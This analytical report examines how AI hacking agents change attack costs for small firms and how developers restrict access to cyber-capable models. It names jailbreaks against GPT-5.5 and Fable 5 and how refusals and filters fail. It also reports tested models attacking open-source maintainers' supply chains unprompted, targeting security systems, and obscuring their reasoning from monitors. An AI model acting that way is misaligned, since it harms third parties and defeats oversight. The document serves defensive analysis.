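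The US cybersecurity agency CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports "numerous incidents" involving AI hacking frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water. CISA found that attackers using these frameworks reach more organisations and try more routes into each, but rely on the same techniques and target the same flaws as before. Otto's *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks in every corner* (2026) notes similar alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany.

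On 3 November, three weeks before the NCSC's announcement, Martin reported that experts were not yet seeing a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. The rise the NCSC reported began in September, so it should already have been visible by early November. If attacks had increased sharply only after Martin's report, that would fit the spread of ARTEX but not the NCSC's dates.

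A better explanation is that the two statements are about different kinds of attack. Software makers were finding and fixing flaws at a record rate, and experts were looking for a matching rise in attacks on those flaws. The NCSC was counting attacks that used AI, which exploited old weaknesses. Both statements can be true if attackers had little need for the newly found flaws.

Attacks that use AI can also increase without any increase in attacks overall. Suppose British organisations suffer 1,000 serious intrusions a month, 10 of which involve AI frameworks. If some of the other attackers switched to ARTEX and the 10 became 100, the total would still be 1,000. The NCSC has not published the figures that would show whether AI is adding attacks or replacing older methods. It seems to expect the total to grow, since its head warned on 3 November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents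 in the coming months.

Greater attention could also explain some of the increase. Once the FBI and others had published descriptions of ARTEX, victims could recognise it in their logs, including in attacks they would previously have blamed on ordinary criminals. This is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because the number of consoles also rose steeply, and Intezer counted those without relying on victims' reports.

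The available numbers are too incomplete to settle the question. CISA gives no count and, as The Hacker News points out, doesn't separate attempts from successful break-ins. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies had been affected. ThreatRoundup reports that the Swiss authorities have confirmed five attacks involving AI agents. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but it can only ban the users it catches, and a ban doesn't mean anyone was attacked. Its count also leaves out misuse of the Chinese models that most ARTEX attackers seem to prefer.

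Some people have blamed AI for too much. In November a string of failures hit American networks, including those of the National Security Agency, the bank JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft's email service. ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) reports that an FBI official said ARTEX did not appear to be connected to any of them.

### Noisy attacks that leave little time

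The NCSC considers the current frameworks easy to detect because they are noisy, though it warns that future ones may be designed to be stealthier. The FBI agrees that the current ones are noisy and says their traffic may well set off alarms, but it adds that an attack can be over before defenders have organised a response.

Both can be right, because noise raises the chance of discovery in each hour while speed reduces the number of hours. Suppose, using invented figures, that a quiet intruder has a 5% chance of discovery per hour and a noisy one has a 50% chance. The chance that somebody notices a three-hour attack before it ends is then 14% for the quiet intruder and about 88% for the noisy one. Noise can therefore more than make up for speed when somebody is watching. Defenders also have to act in time, which is why the FBI recommends that organisations set their systems to cut off suspicious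 accounts and machines automatically and have staff review the decision afterwards.

Automatic defences have stopped some of these attacks from spreading. The FBI's November alert describes agents that tried several ways to reach the servers that control a network's accounts, but security software blocked them. Few very small firms have similar software.

### How much of the work the AI did

Investigators can rarely watch an attacker's AI at work, so they usually infer its role from the pattern of activity that the victim's systems recorded. The firewall campaign is an exception, because AWS could read the criminals' plans and code. Researchers have similar evidence from some of the exposed ARTEX consoles.

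According to the FBI's December warning, signs of an AI-run attack include decisions made faster than a person could make them, quick changes to failed requests, and immediate use of newly discovered login details. Speed alone proves little, since attackers have run automatic scripts for decades. The response to failure is more informative, because a simple script repeats the same attempt or stops, while an agent takes account of the error and tries something different. A skilled person with good tools can do that too, but more slowly.

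Some ARTEX attacks leave the tool's name in the victim's records. This makes careless operators easy to identify, but may give a misleading picture of the others. According to The Hacker News, the security company ReversingLabs has studied 184 builds of ARTEX from 11 modified versions. An operator who renames the tool removes the clearest sign of its use. Official counts could therefore miss many attacks that AI ran, while including others in which it did very little.

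The label "AI-assisted" can cover almost any amount of help. PC Gamer reported that American agencies warned of AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure after intrusions into water systems. An expert quoted in the article saw the intrusions as a continuation of activity by a group with suspected links to Iran. If that group was already attacking the same kind of equipment, AI may have sped up the attacks without causing them.

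Investigators don't know what each attacker could have done without AI. The closest estimate is AWS's judgement that the firewall campaign would have needed a larger and more skilled team without AI, which rests on the investigators' experience rather than a comparison. The NCSC and CISA agree that the techniques are old. If so, AI should mainly affect how many organisations attackers reach and how quickly, but nobody has measured either well.

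### Why most of the known victims are large

The attacks on banks, foreign ministries, federal agencies and the European Commission are relevant to weakly defended systems, even though these organisations have little in common with a 20-person kitchen firm. The FBI says that ARTEX is particularly good at finding the parts of an organisation that get less attention than its main systems, such as supplier portals, old services and applications that one department set up for itself. A large organisation may defend its main systems well and still have dozens of these.

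Attacks on large organisations are also more likely to become known. These organisations have staff who read the logs and duties to tell regulators and customers, and journalists follow up on their failures. A security company such as CrowdStrike mostly sees attacks on its own customers. If ARTEX agents broke into the kitchen firm and copied its files, the firm would probably not notice, and if it did, it could not tell whether the attacker was an agent or a person. The low number of small firms among the known victims is therefore weak evidence that attackers are leaving them alone.

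It could still reflect the attackers' priorities. Several of the known ARTEX users are groups linked to the Chinese state, which have more use for a foreign ministry's correspondence than for kitchen drawings. The criminals in the firewall campaign did not share that preference, but AWS did not publish how large their victims were, and some clusters seemed to belong to large organisations or to companies that manage IT for others.

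Many small firms may be exposed through those IT companies. About two-thirds of British firms with 10 to 49 staff pay an outside company for cyber security, and ConnectWise sells largely to such companies. Some of the 2,250 tenants in the October attack could well have been small firms that had never drawn an attacker's attention. They could have been attacked even if their own passwords and updates were in order, because the agents were using the supplier's accounts.

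## What an attack costs and why small organisations become worth attacking

For a long time the kitchen firm had some protection because breaking in would have taken an expert hours that they could spend on a richer victim. How much of that protection is left depends on how much an attack costs, how many weak firms an attacker can find and what share of victims pay.

### Why careless firms usually escaped

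Most people who neglect security come to no harm in a given year. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) explains this by distinguishing two kinds of attack. A scalable attack costs almost the same however many people it reaches. For example, sending ten million fraudulent emails costs hardly more than sending five million (Threatpost, *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*). A non-scalable attack needs work on each victim, such as studying a company's network, so attacking twice as many victims costs about twice as much.

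Criminals who work on one victim at a time reach far fewer people than those who attack many at once, so they need victims who are worth much more than the average, and few are. Suppose one firm in a town of 100 firms could pay a ransom of $10 million and the others $100,000 each. The average is about $199,000, so 99 of the 100 firms fall below it. The criminals also have to identify the rich firm from outside. A 20-person firm therefore got the same phishing emails as everyone else, but expert attackers seldom singled it out.

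Even obvious weaknesses can go unused for this reason. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, give the example of a bank account that anyone can get into if they know the name of the customer's dog. Such accounts exist, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth. Someone who attacks a large population pays for every attempt, including the failures, so the attack has to be profitable on average. Many attacks are not, even when some potential victims would be very profitable.

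### How language models change the price

Criminals used to choose between attacking many victims in the same way and tailoring attacks to a few. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argued that language models would let them tailor attacks to many. In their simple formula, the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building the attack. Models can lower that cost, which makes software with few users worth attacking. They can also raise the profit per victim by adapting the attack to each one.

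To test the first idea, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the code of 200 browser extensions (small add-on programs), each with fewer than 1,000 users. Few human attackers would bother with such obscure programs. The model reported 54 flaws. The researchers confirmed 19 of them, including three severe ones. The model's work cost $270, or $90 per severe flaw, but people still had to check the reports. When the researchers told the developers, only one replied. Small software projects, like small firms, often have nobody responsible for security.

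The test of the second idea used the emails of 150 employees of Enron, the bankrupt American energy company. A model was asked to describe the people each employee wrote to. It correctly worked out that one man was having an affair, which a criminal could use to blackmail him. Processing the whole collection this way would have cost several thousand dollars. Using a model to search for passwords was cheaper, at $60 to $100, and found about twice as many as a conventional tool that cost $1.50.

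Some attacks still cost too much in 2025. Carlini and colleagues also had a model examine a million public images, at about one cent each, and found 12 that contained sensitive financial information, or more than $800 per useful image. They did not consider this profitable yet, but expected falling prices to make it so.

An attack by an AI agent is still non-scalable by Herley's definition, because each additional victim takes additional tokens to attack. However, the cost of attacking each victim changes.

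### A simple model of the cost per break-in

Suppose a criminal first screens firms for weaknesses and then attacks only the weak ones. Screening one candidate costs s, and a share w of the candidates are weak. An attack on a weak firm costs c and succeeds with probability p. The criminal has to screen 1/w candidates on average to find a weak one, so each attack costs s/w + c in total. Dividing by the chance of success gives the cost per break-in:

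K = (s/w + c) / p

The table compares a human expert with an AI agent. Most of the numbers are assumptions, chosen to be easy to follow.

| | Human expert | AI agent | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening one candidate (s) | $1 | $1 | Assumed |
| Share of candidates that are weak (w) | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 | Assumed |
| One attack (c) | $2,000 | $168 | Expert: AISI's estimate of 20 hours, at an assumed $100 an hour. Agent: median cost in an AISI test |
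| Chance of success against a weak firm (p) | 50% | 50% | Assumed |
| **Cost per break-in (K)** | **$4,100** | **$436** | Calculated |
| Share of victims who pay | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | Assumed |
| **Break-even payment** | **$41,000** | **$4,360** | Calculated |

The break-even payment is the average ransom that would just cover the criminal's costs. Many 20-person firms would struggle to find $41,000 at short notice, but $4,360 is about the price of a few laptops. If the assumptions are roughly right, firms that were too small to be worth an expert's time are now large enough to be worth attacking.

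The 20 hours are for The Last Ones, a weakly defended test network, and the $168 is GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, a hardened one, so comparing them doesn't show how much cheaper AI is. An agent could probably attack an easier network for less. RAND's agent completed three attack chains for under $20 altogether, and if c were $20, a break-in would cost $140.

Neither figure includes the cost of gaining initial access, because the attackers started inside both test networks. The $168 also leaves out the operator's time and whatever it takes to get such a model to work without its safeguards.

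*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that attacks in general are profitable even at low success rates, if attempts are cheap and numerous enough. On the table's figures, an agent that succeeded only once in 20 attempts would cost $4,360 per break-in, close to the cost for an expert who succeeds half the time.

### Why screening matters

If a criminal skipped the screening and sent the agent after every candidate, each break-in would take 100 attacks, because only one firm in 50 is weak and half of the attacks on weak firms fail. Those attacks would cost $16,800, about four times the cost of a break-in by an expert who screens first. A cheap agent therefore helps most when the attacker already has a list of likely victims, as the criminals in the FortiGate campaign did.

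Screening also takes up a larger share of the budget as attacks become cheaper. It accounts for about 2% of the expert's costs in the table and 23% of the agent's. Even if the attack itself were free, a break-in would still cost $100.

The model assumes perfect screening, which no attacker has. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) compares choosing victims to medical testing, where false alarms can outnumber real cases if the condition is rare. He cites mammograms, which detect about 94% of cancers and wrongly flag about 6.5% of healthy people. If 20 of 1,000 firms were weak, screening with those error rates would flag about 19 weak firms and 64 sound ones. If the agent spent $168 on each flagged firm and never got into a sound one, its cost per break-in would rise from $436 to about $1,580.

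Some weaknesses, such as an exposed login page, are easy to recognise from outside. A criminal after money also needs a firm that would pay, which is much harder to recognise. Herley calculates that if one target in 10,000 is profitable and the attacker needs one in 20 attacks to succeed, the attacker has to find a sign that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest.

### Turning access into money

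A break-in earns nothing by itself. Herley points out that banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves with stolen bank passwords need accomplices to pass the money on, and they have too few accomplices to use all the passwords. Control of somebody's computer is worth even less. He cites a 2011 study in which criminals paid $100 to $180 per thousand infected machines in developed markets, or less than 20 cents each. At that price, a break-in that costs $436 isn't worth doing just to sell the machine. Ransom is more lucrative because the victim may value its files highly even if they are worthless to everyone else.

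Most victims don't pay. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of the extortion cases the company handled in the third quarter ended without a payment. The median payment was $400,000. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that just under 21% of the 29 clients of GuidePoint, another security company, paid, down from half of 18 clients a year earlier. The average payment was $321,000.

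These companies' clients could afford professional negotiators, and many of GuidePoint's had insurance, so the figures are little guide to a firm that might pay $5,000 and tell nobody. The break-even payment in the table is about a hundredth of Coveware's median, so a payment could be far below that median and still be profitable for the attacker. It is not known whether small firms would make such payments.

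The best test of mass extortion comes from a criminal gang called CL0P. It repeatedly exploited an unknown flaw in a widely used business product, stole data from as many of the product's users as possible and then demanded money from each. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates how many paid:

| Campaign | Organisations affected | Share that paid |
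|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | More than 100 | About 25% |
| GoAnywhere, early 2023 | 100–150 | Nearly 20% |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None that Coveware recorded |

Coveware concludes that the economics got worse for attackers with each campaign. The share of victims who paid fell, but the estimates imply 50 to 75 payers for MOVEit, probably more than in either earlier campaign. For a while, attackers could make up for the lower payment rate by reaching more victims. The Cleo campaign shows the limit of that strategy. Under the table's assumptions, if only 2.5% of victims paid, the agent's break-even payment would rise to $17,440, which many small firms could not afford.

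CL0P stole data in these campaigns but didn't encrypt the victims' files. Coveware expects criminals to go back to encryption, because a company that cannot work has a stronger reason to pay than one offered only a doubtful promise to keep its stolen data secret. That would put the kitchen firm at greater risk, because its only backup is attached to the server and could be encrypted too.

Someone also has to read the stolen files, set a price, negotiate and launder the payment. If this work costs $1,000 per break-in for both the expert and the agent, the break-even payment rises to $51,000 for the expert and $14,360 for the agent. The expert's break-even payment is then less than four times the agent's, down from more than nine times, because the agent's operator still needs people for this work. Models could take over some of it, and the Enron test suggests that they can already find the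 most damaging secrets in a victim's files. Laundering is harder to automate because it depends on accounts and accomplices.

If criminals have more break-ins than time to exploit them, they will probably deal with the richest victims first. Many small firms could then be broken into without receiving a ransom demand. AI may also help criminals who used to attack small firms move up to larger ones. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) treats this separately from an increase in the number of attacks, and considers ransomware against both small and large companies. The cost model above cannot account for this move to larger firms because it does not include the cost of attacking richer victims.

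### Arrest, competition and alarms

Cheaper tokens don't reduce the risk of arrest. Suppose each attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of eventually leading to an arrest. At the table's success and payment rates, a criminal who asks for $400,000 needs about 20 attacks to earn that amount, and runs about a 0.2% risk of arrest. A criminal who collects $10,000 from each paying victim needs about 800 attacks to earn the same amount, which raises the risk to almost 8%.

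Each attack on a small victim may be less risky for the attacker, though, because the police have less reason to pursue the case. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that an attack on a large system shared by many banks invites investigation and retaliation, so criminals who want profit spread their attacks over softer targets at the edges.

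Herley noted in a talk that independent attackers compete for the same victims, which lowers the return for all of them. If two gangs each spend $436 to break into the same firms and share the payments equally, their break-even payment doubles to $8,720.

The number of ransomware groups has grown. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Check Point counted a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter. *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) reports that the ten largest groups accounted for less than half of the activity. Low costs may have attracted some of the new groups, but neither article's figures separate the effect of AI from other causes. If victims keep refusing to pay, some of these groups will presumably give up.

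Noisy tools can also make break-ins more expensive. If defenders noticed and stopped half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the agent's cost per break-in would double to $872. AISI's $168 does not include this cost. Noise also has a slower effect, because attacks on large numbers of people are easy to notice and so attract both imitators and better defences, as Herley observes. At the kitchen firm, which has no logs, noise does not raise the attacker's costs, so such firms are the cheapest victims for anyone using the current tools.

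### Whether hardening one firm moves the attacker to the next

*Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* analyses several games, including a "weakest target" game in which the attacker hits whoever has the least protection. A firm then needs only to be slightly better protected than the worst, and its spending sends the attacker to somebody else. Firms can also spend money on limiting their losses, for example by keeping a backup away from the server, which doesn't make other firms more likely to be attacked.

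When one firm hardens its systems, attackers may move to another. How much this happens depends on how many attacks they can carry out. Suppose 20 of 1,000 firms are weak, including the kitchen firm, and a group of human experts has time for five attacks. If the kitchen firm hardens its systems, the experts still attack five of the other 19, and the total damage stays the same. A group with AI agents might attack all 20. If the kitchen firm then hardens its systems, the group attacks the other 19, which are no worse off because it would have attacked them anyway. Cheap attacks should therefore reduce displacement, which makes each firm's hardening more useful to society as a whole.

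The criminals in the FortiGate campaign moved on when they met resistance, but nobody knows whether they would have attacked their next victims anyway.

When many firms strengthen their defences, weak ones become harder to find. If the weak share falls from 1 in 50 to 1 in 500, the attacker spends $500 on screening for each weak firm instead of $50. The expert's cost per break-in then rises by about a fifth, from $4,100 to $5,000, while the agent's triples, from $436 to $1,336. Widespread strengthening of defences would therefore offset a good part of the savings from AI.

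It could also raise the risk for the firms that remain weak. With a budget of $10,000, the agent's operator could pay for about 23 break-ins before the change and between seven and eight after it. The number of break-ins falls by two-thirds, but the number of weak firms falls by nine-tenths, so each remaining weak firm is more than three times as likely to be broken into. This assumes criminals keep spending the same amount. Some might stop because the returns are too low, and others might look for a different weakness that more firms still have.

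### When the victim is a route to somebody else

A small firm can be worth attacking even if it would never pay a ransom. An attacker may want the kitchen firm's login for the national housebuilder's ordering system more than anything on the firm's own server. If one small firm in 100 offers a way into a large company, and that access is worth $100,000 to the attacker, it adds $1,000 to the average value of a break-in, more than twice what the agent's break-in costs. Suppliers become more attractive targets as the large company improves its own defences.

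Software projects run by one or two volunteers are an extreme case. They have no money for a ransom, but their code may run on thousands of other people's machines. AI models, as well as criminals, might attack others through such projects. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach their targets through a supplier, more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes attempts aimed at the maintainers of such projects.

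Spies and saboteurs do not need to make money from a break-in. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* describes a state preparing to cause disruption as nearly indifferent to cost. A small supplier is protected from such an attacker only if breaking into it gives no access to a target the attacker wants.

The kitchen firm's customers can suffer as well, because it holds their names, addresses and home plans, which a thief could use to defraud them. Suppose break-ins cost the firm an average of $2,000 a year and its customers and business partners another $6,000. A measure that cost $3,000 a year and stopped all the break-ins would prevent $8,000 of losses a year. But the firm would be $1,000 a year worse off, so an owner who looked only at the firm's own accounts would turn the measure down.

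## Limiting who can use the most capable models

The kitchen firm's owner has little reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits other people. An AI developer can make attacks harder for many criminals at once by limiting who can use its models and for what. How much that helps a small firm depends on whether its attackers need the restricted models.

### The controls developers have

Developers combine several controls because each one misses some misuse. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Filters, also called classifiers, are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Developers also monitor accounts for suspicious patterns over many conversations and can ban users as a result. For their most capable models, they also check who the customer is and release the model in stages, starting with defenders they have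 vetted.

| Control | Misuse it can stop | Misuse it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Openly harmful requests from people who give up easily | Harmful requests that look like ordinary security work |
| Filters | Many requests that the model alone would have answered | Requests that look harmless one at a time |
| Account monitoring | Long or repeated misuse by one customer | An attack that ends before anyone reviews the account |
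| Identity checks | Strangers' use of the least restricted versions | Misuse by an approved customer, or by someone using that customer's account |
| Staged release | Most misuse of a model before its wider release | Misuse of other models, or of the same model later |

Attackers and defenders often ask models for the same things. Both the kitchen firm's IT provider and a criminal might ask whether anyone could break into the firewall. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Both models date from late 2025, and developers have since added stronger filters, but these don't solve the problem Uren points to, that a request alone doesn't reveal the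 user's intent.

Developers have to decide how much harmless work to block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the filters block even though they are probably harmless. Widening the margin stops more attackers but also gets in the way of more defenders.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic took the most restrictive approach in April 2026, when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected organisations to secure their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos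 to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) supported the decision on the day it was announced.

The partners soon found flaws faster than people could fix them. By 22 May 2026, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Of the flaws that the model rated as serious in those projects, 1,752 were checked, mostly by outside security firms. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

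Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked it to slow down. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier found the low number of fixes suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without seeing the details. The number was low partly because maintainers customarily get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and many of the reports were only weeks old. Anthropic also has a good reason for secrecy, since publishing details of unfixed flaws would help attackers, but outsiders can't check its claims for months.

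### Whether Mythos's abilities were overstated

Restricting a model makes more sense if it can do something that other models can't. Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) considered finding flaws in software separately from building exploits, the programs that take advantage of those flaws.

To measure how well models build exploits, the research group combined about 15 benchmarks into one index. It found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, though the 90% interval is wide, at three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were about equal, partly because they were looking at results from an early version of Mythos Preview.

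The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times the number it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. But Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search for flaws, and older models with the same budget might have found many of them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, had already used other AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

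Epoch concluded that the model was probably better at finding flaws because it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. If so, the restriction mainly kept attackers from using the model to build exploits, and defenders outside the project could do much of the searching with public models. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a code-checking product based on the public model Opus 4.7, customers used it to fix over 2,100 flaws. Most were fixing their own code, which is quicker than waiting for a volunteer to do it.

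### The general release of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with filters. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model without the cyber filters, and only vetted partners got it. When Fable's filters detect a request about hacking, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic reported that the filters, which also cover biology and attempts to copy the model, affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Most sessions have nothing to do with security, so the share must be much higher for people who do security work.

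A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak, although AISI made progress towards one in a short trial. AISI's experts had found one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Anthropic doubts that anyone can prevent jailbreaks completely. It aims to make them so slow and expensive that it can detect them before criminals use them at scale, and it now keeps all traffic on models such as Fable 5 for 30 days to help detect them.

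Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Fortune (2026) reports that the ban applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off all users. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The government had acted on a report from Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then repeated the work with other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 could produce the demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the controls withheld nothing that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere, since Kimi K2.7 is an open-weight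 model. Anthropic later trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

The episode led Anthropic to propose a common scale for judging jailbreaks, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. So would almost any jailbreak used against the kitchen firm, because existing tools can already break into its systems.

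### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" rating

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after delaying parts of its development and release to strengthen safeguards. It was the first model to get the company's "Critical" rating for cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies for this rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

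Both conditions concern hardened targets, so a model can fall well short of "Critical" and still take over the kitchen firm's server. A bank or a software maker can learn much more from the rating than a small firm can.

OpenAI gave ordinary customers Astra with filters, and gave a small group of testers first access to its advanced security abilities. It planned to widen access for defenders through Daybreak, its programme for them. Daybreak gained two tiers in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Daybreak Blue gave members GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber filters, and Daybreak Red gave them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for advanced research on security flaws. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that Anthropic and Google also put their most cyber-capable configurations behind separate access tiers.

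Some of Astra's safeguards are meant to prevent attacks that nobody requested, like the one on Hugging Face. Filtering users' requests can't stop these, so OpenAI also monitors the model's reasoning and actions and halts tasks that appear unauthorised. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests and Astra never did. OpenAI has since cautioned that a lack of failures in its tests doesn't prove the model is reliable elsewhere. Astra is also less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor.

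### What a 91.5% refusal rate means

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who gets a refusal can try again. If a model refuses each attempt with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

P = 1 − rⁿ

| Attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol (r = 59%) | GPT-6 Astra (r = 91.5%) |
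|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 93% | 36% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 59% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 99% |

On these assumptions, Astra delays a persistent attacker but does not stop them, raising the average number of attempts before a success from about 2.5 to about 12.

Real attempts are not independent. For example, 8.5% of the prompts might always work and the rest never. Repeating a failed prompt would then be useless, but anyone who found a working one could reuse it and share it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accounts for retries in a separate test, which the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts by an attacker that adapts to its answers. Astra did better than earlier models on that test too.

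OpenAI's jailbreak tests also exclude the filters that customers face, so 8.5% overstates an attacker's chances against the product. The test design may partly explain the gap between the two models. OpenAI's system card says that the fixed set of prompts came from programs instructed to get past GPT models, and that earlier models were expected to score lower. Half of the prompts came from a program that was not used in Astra's training, which makes Astra's score more credible.

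Retries become much less useful if they can cost the attacker the account. Suppose, as an invented figure, that each refused attempt has a chance b = 20% of leading to a ban. The chance of succeeding before the ban is then:

P = (1 − r) / (1 − r + r × b)

This comes to about 32% for Astra and about 78% for Sol. A second account would raise a criminal's chance against Astra to 53%. Refusals and bans therefore work best when new accounts are hard to get, so identity checks are useful even for models that are open to the public.

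### Open-weight models and resold access

Martin reports that the NCSC attributes the low cost of recent attacks partly to hacking frameworks, such as ARTEX, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is a connection that lets software use a model directly. A reseller's customers still face the model's refusals and filters, but the developer can identify only the account holder, not who is behind the requests. If the developer bans the account, the customers can move to another one.

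With an open-weight model, the developer has no accounts to monitor and no way to withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that users can often reverse refusal training once they have the model's files. In many cases they don't need to, because the model already complies. The nonprofit SaferAI found, for example, that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

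Such models are also cheap to run. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token attempt on one of its cyber ranges at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

What the restrictions still protect is a lead in capability. On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks. AISI's July estimate of four to seven months was down from six to ten for most of 2025, but the two groups used different tests and models, so their figures don't show whether the gap has started to widen again. Applying Epoch's lag to results from earlier tests gives a rough timetable:

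| Ability | Closed model shown to have it | Expected in open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Solve RAND's attack tasks on a novice's instructions | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | August–September 2026 |
| Take over The Last Ones, an undefended network | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | October–November 2026 |
| Take over Zero Energy, a hardened network | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | March–April 2027 |

These dates are projections, and the later ones could prove too early if open-weight models don't repeat the recent jumps in capability. In AISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of The Last Ones and then got stuck.

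The order of the rows is more reliable than the dates. Developers' controls can no longer prevent an attack once a freely available model is good enough for it, and attacks on weak systems need the least ability. Breaking into the kitchen firm's server belongs in the first row. Uren similarly wrote in June that ordinary hacking no longer required frontier models, and that the hacker in his example could have done the same with a model running locally.

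### Time gained and defensive work lost

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. Anthropic restricted access so that important software could be fixed first.

A head start of six or seven months is useful to a software maker with its own engineers. Anthropic's count of 75 fixes for 530 flaws suggests that volunteer maintainers benefit less, because they lack the time to make repairs. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. Restricting access for longer would help these projects mainly if somebody also paid for more people to fix the flaws.

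The kitchen firm benefits only once the fixes reach its machines. Until then, each published fix can help attackers. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes that were public but not yet in users' browsers into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A firm two years behind on updates gives attackers far more time than the delay in updating Firefox did.

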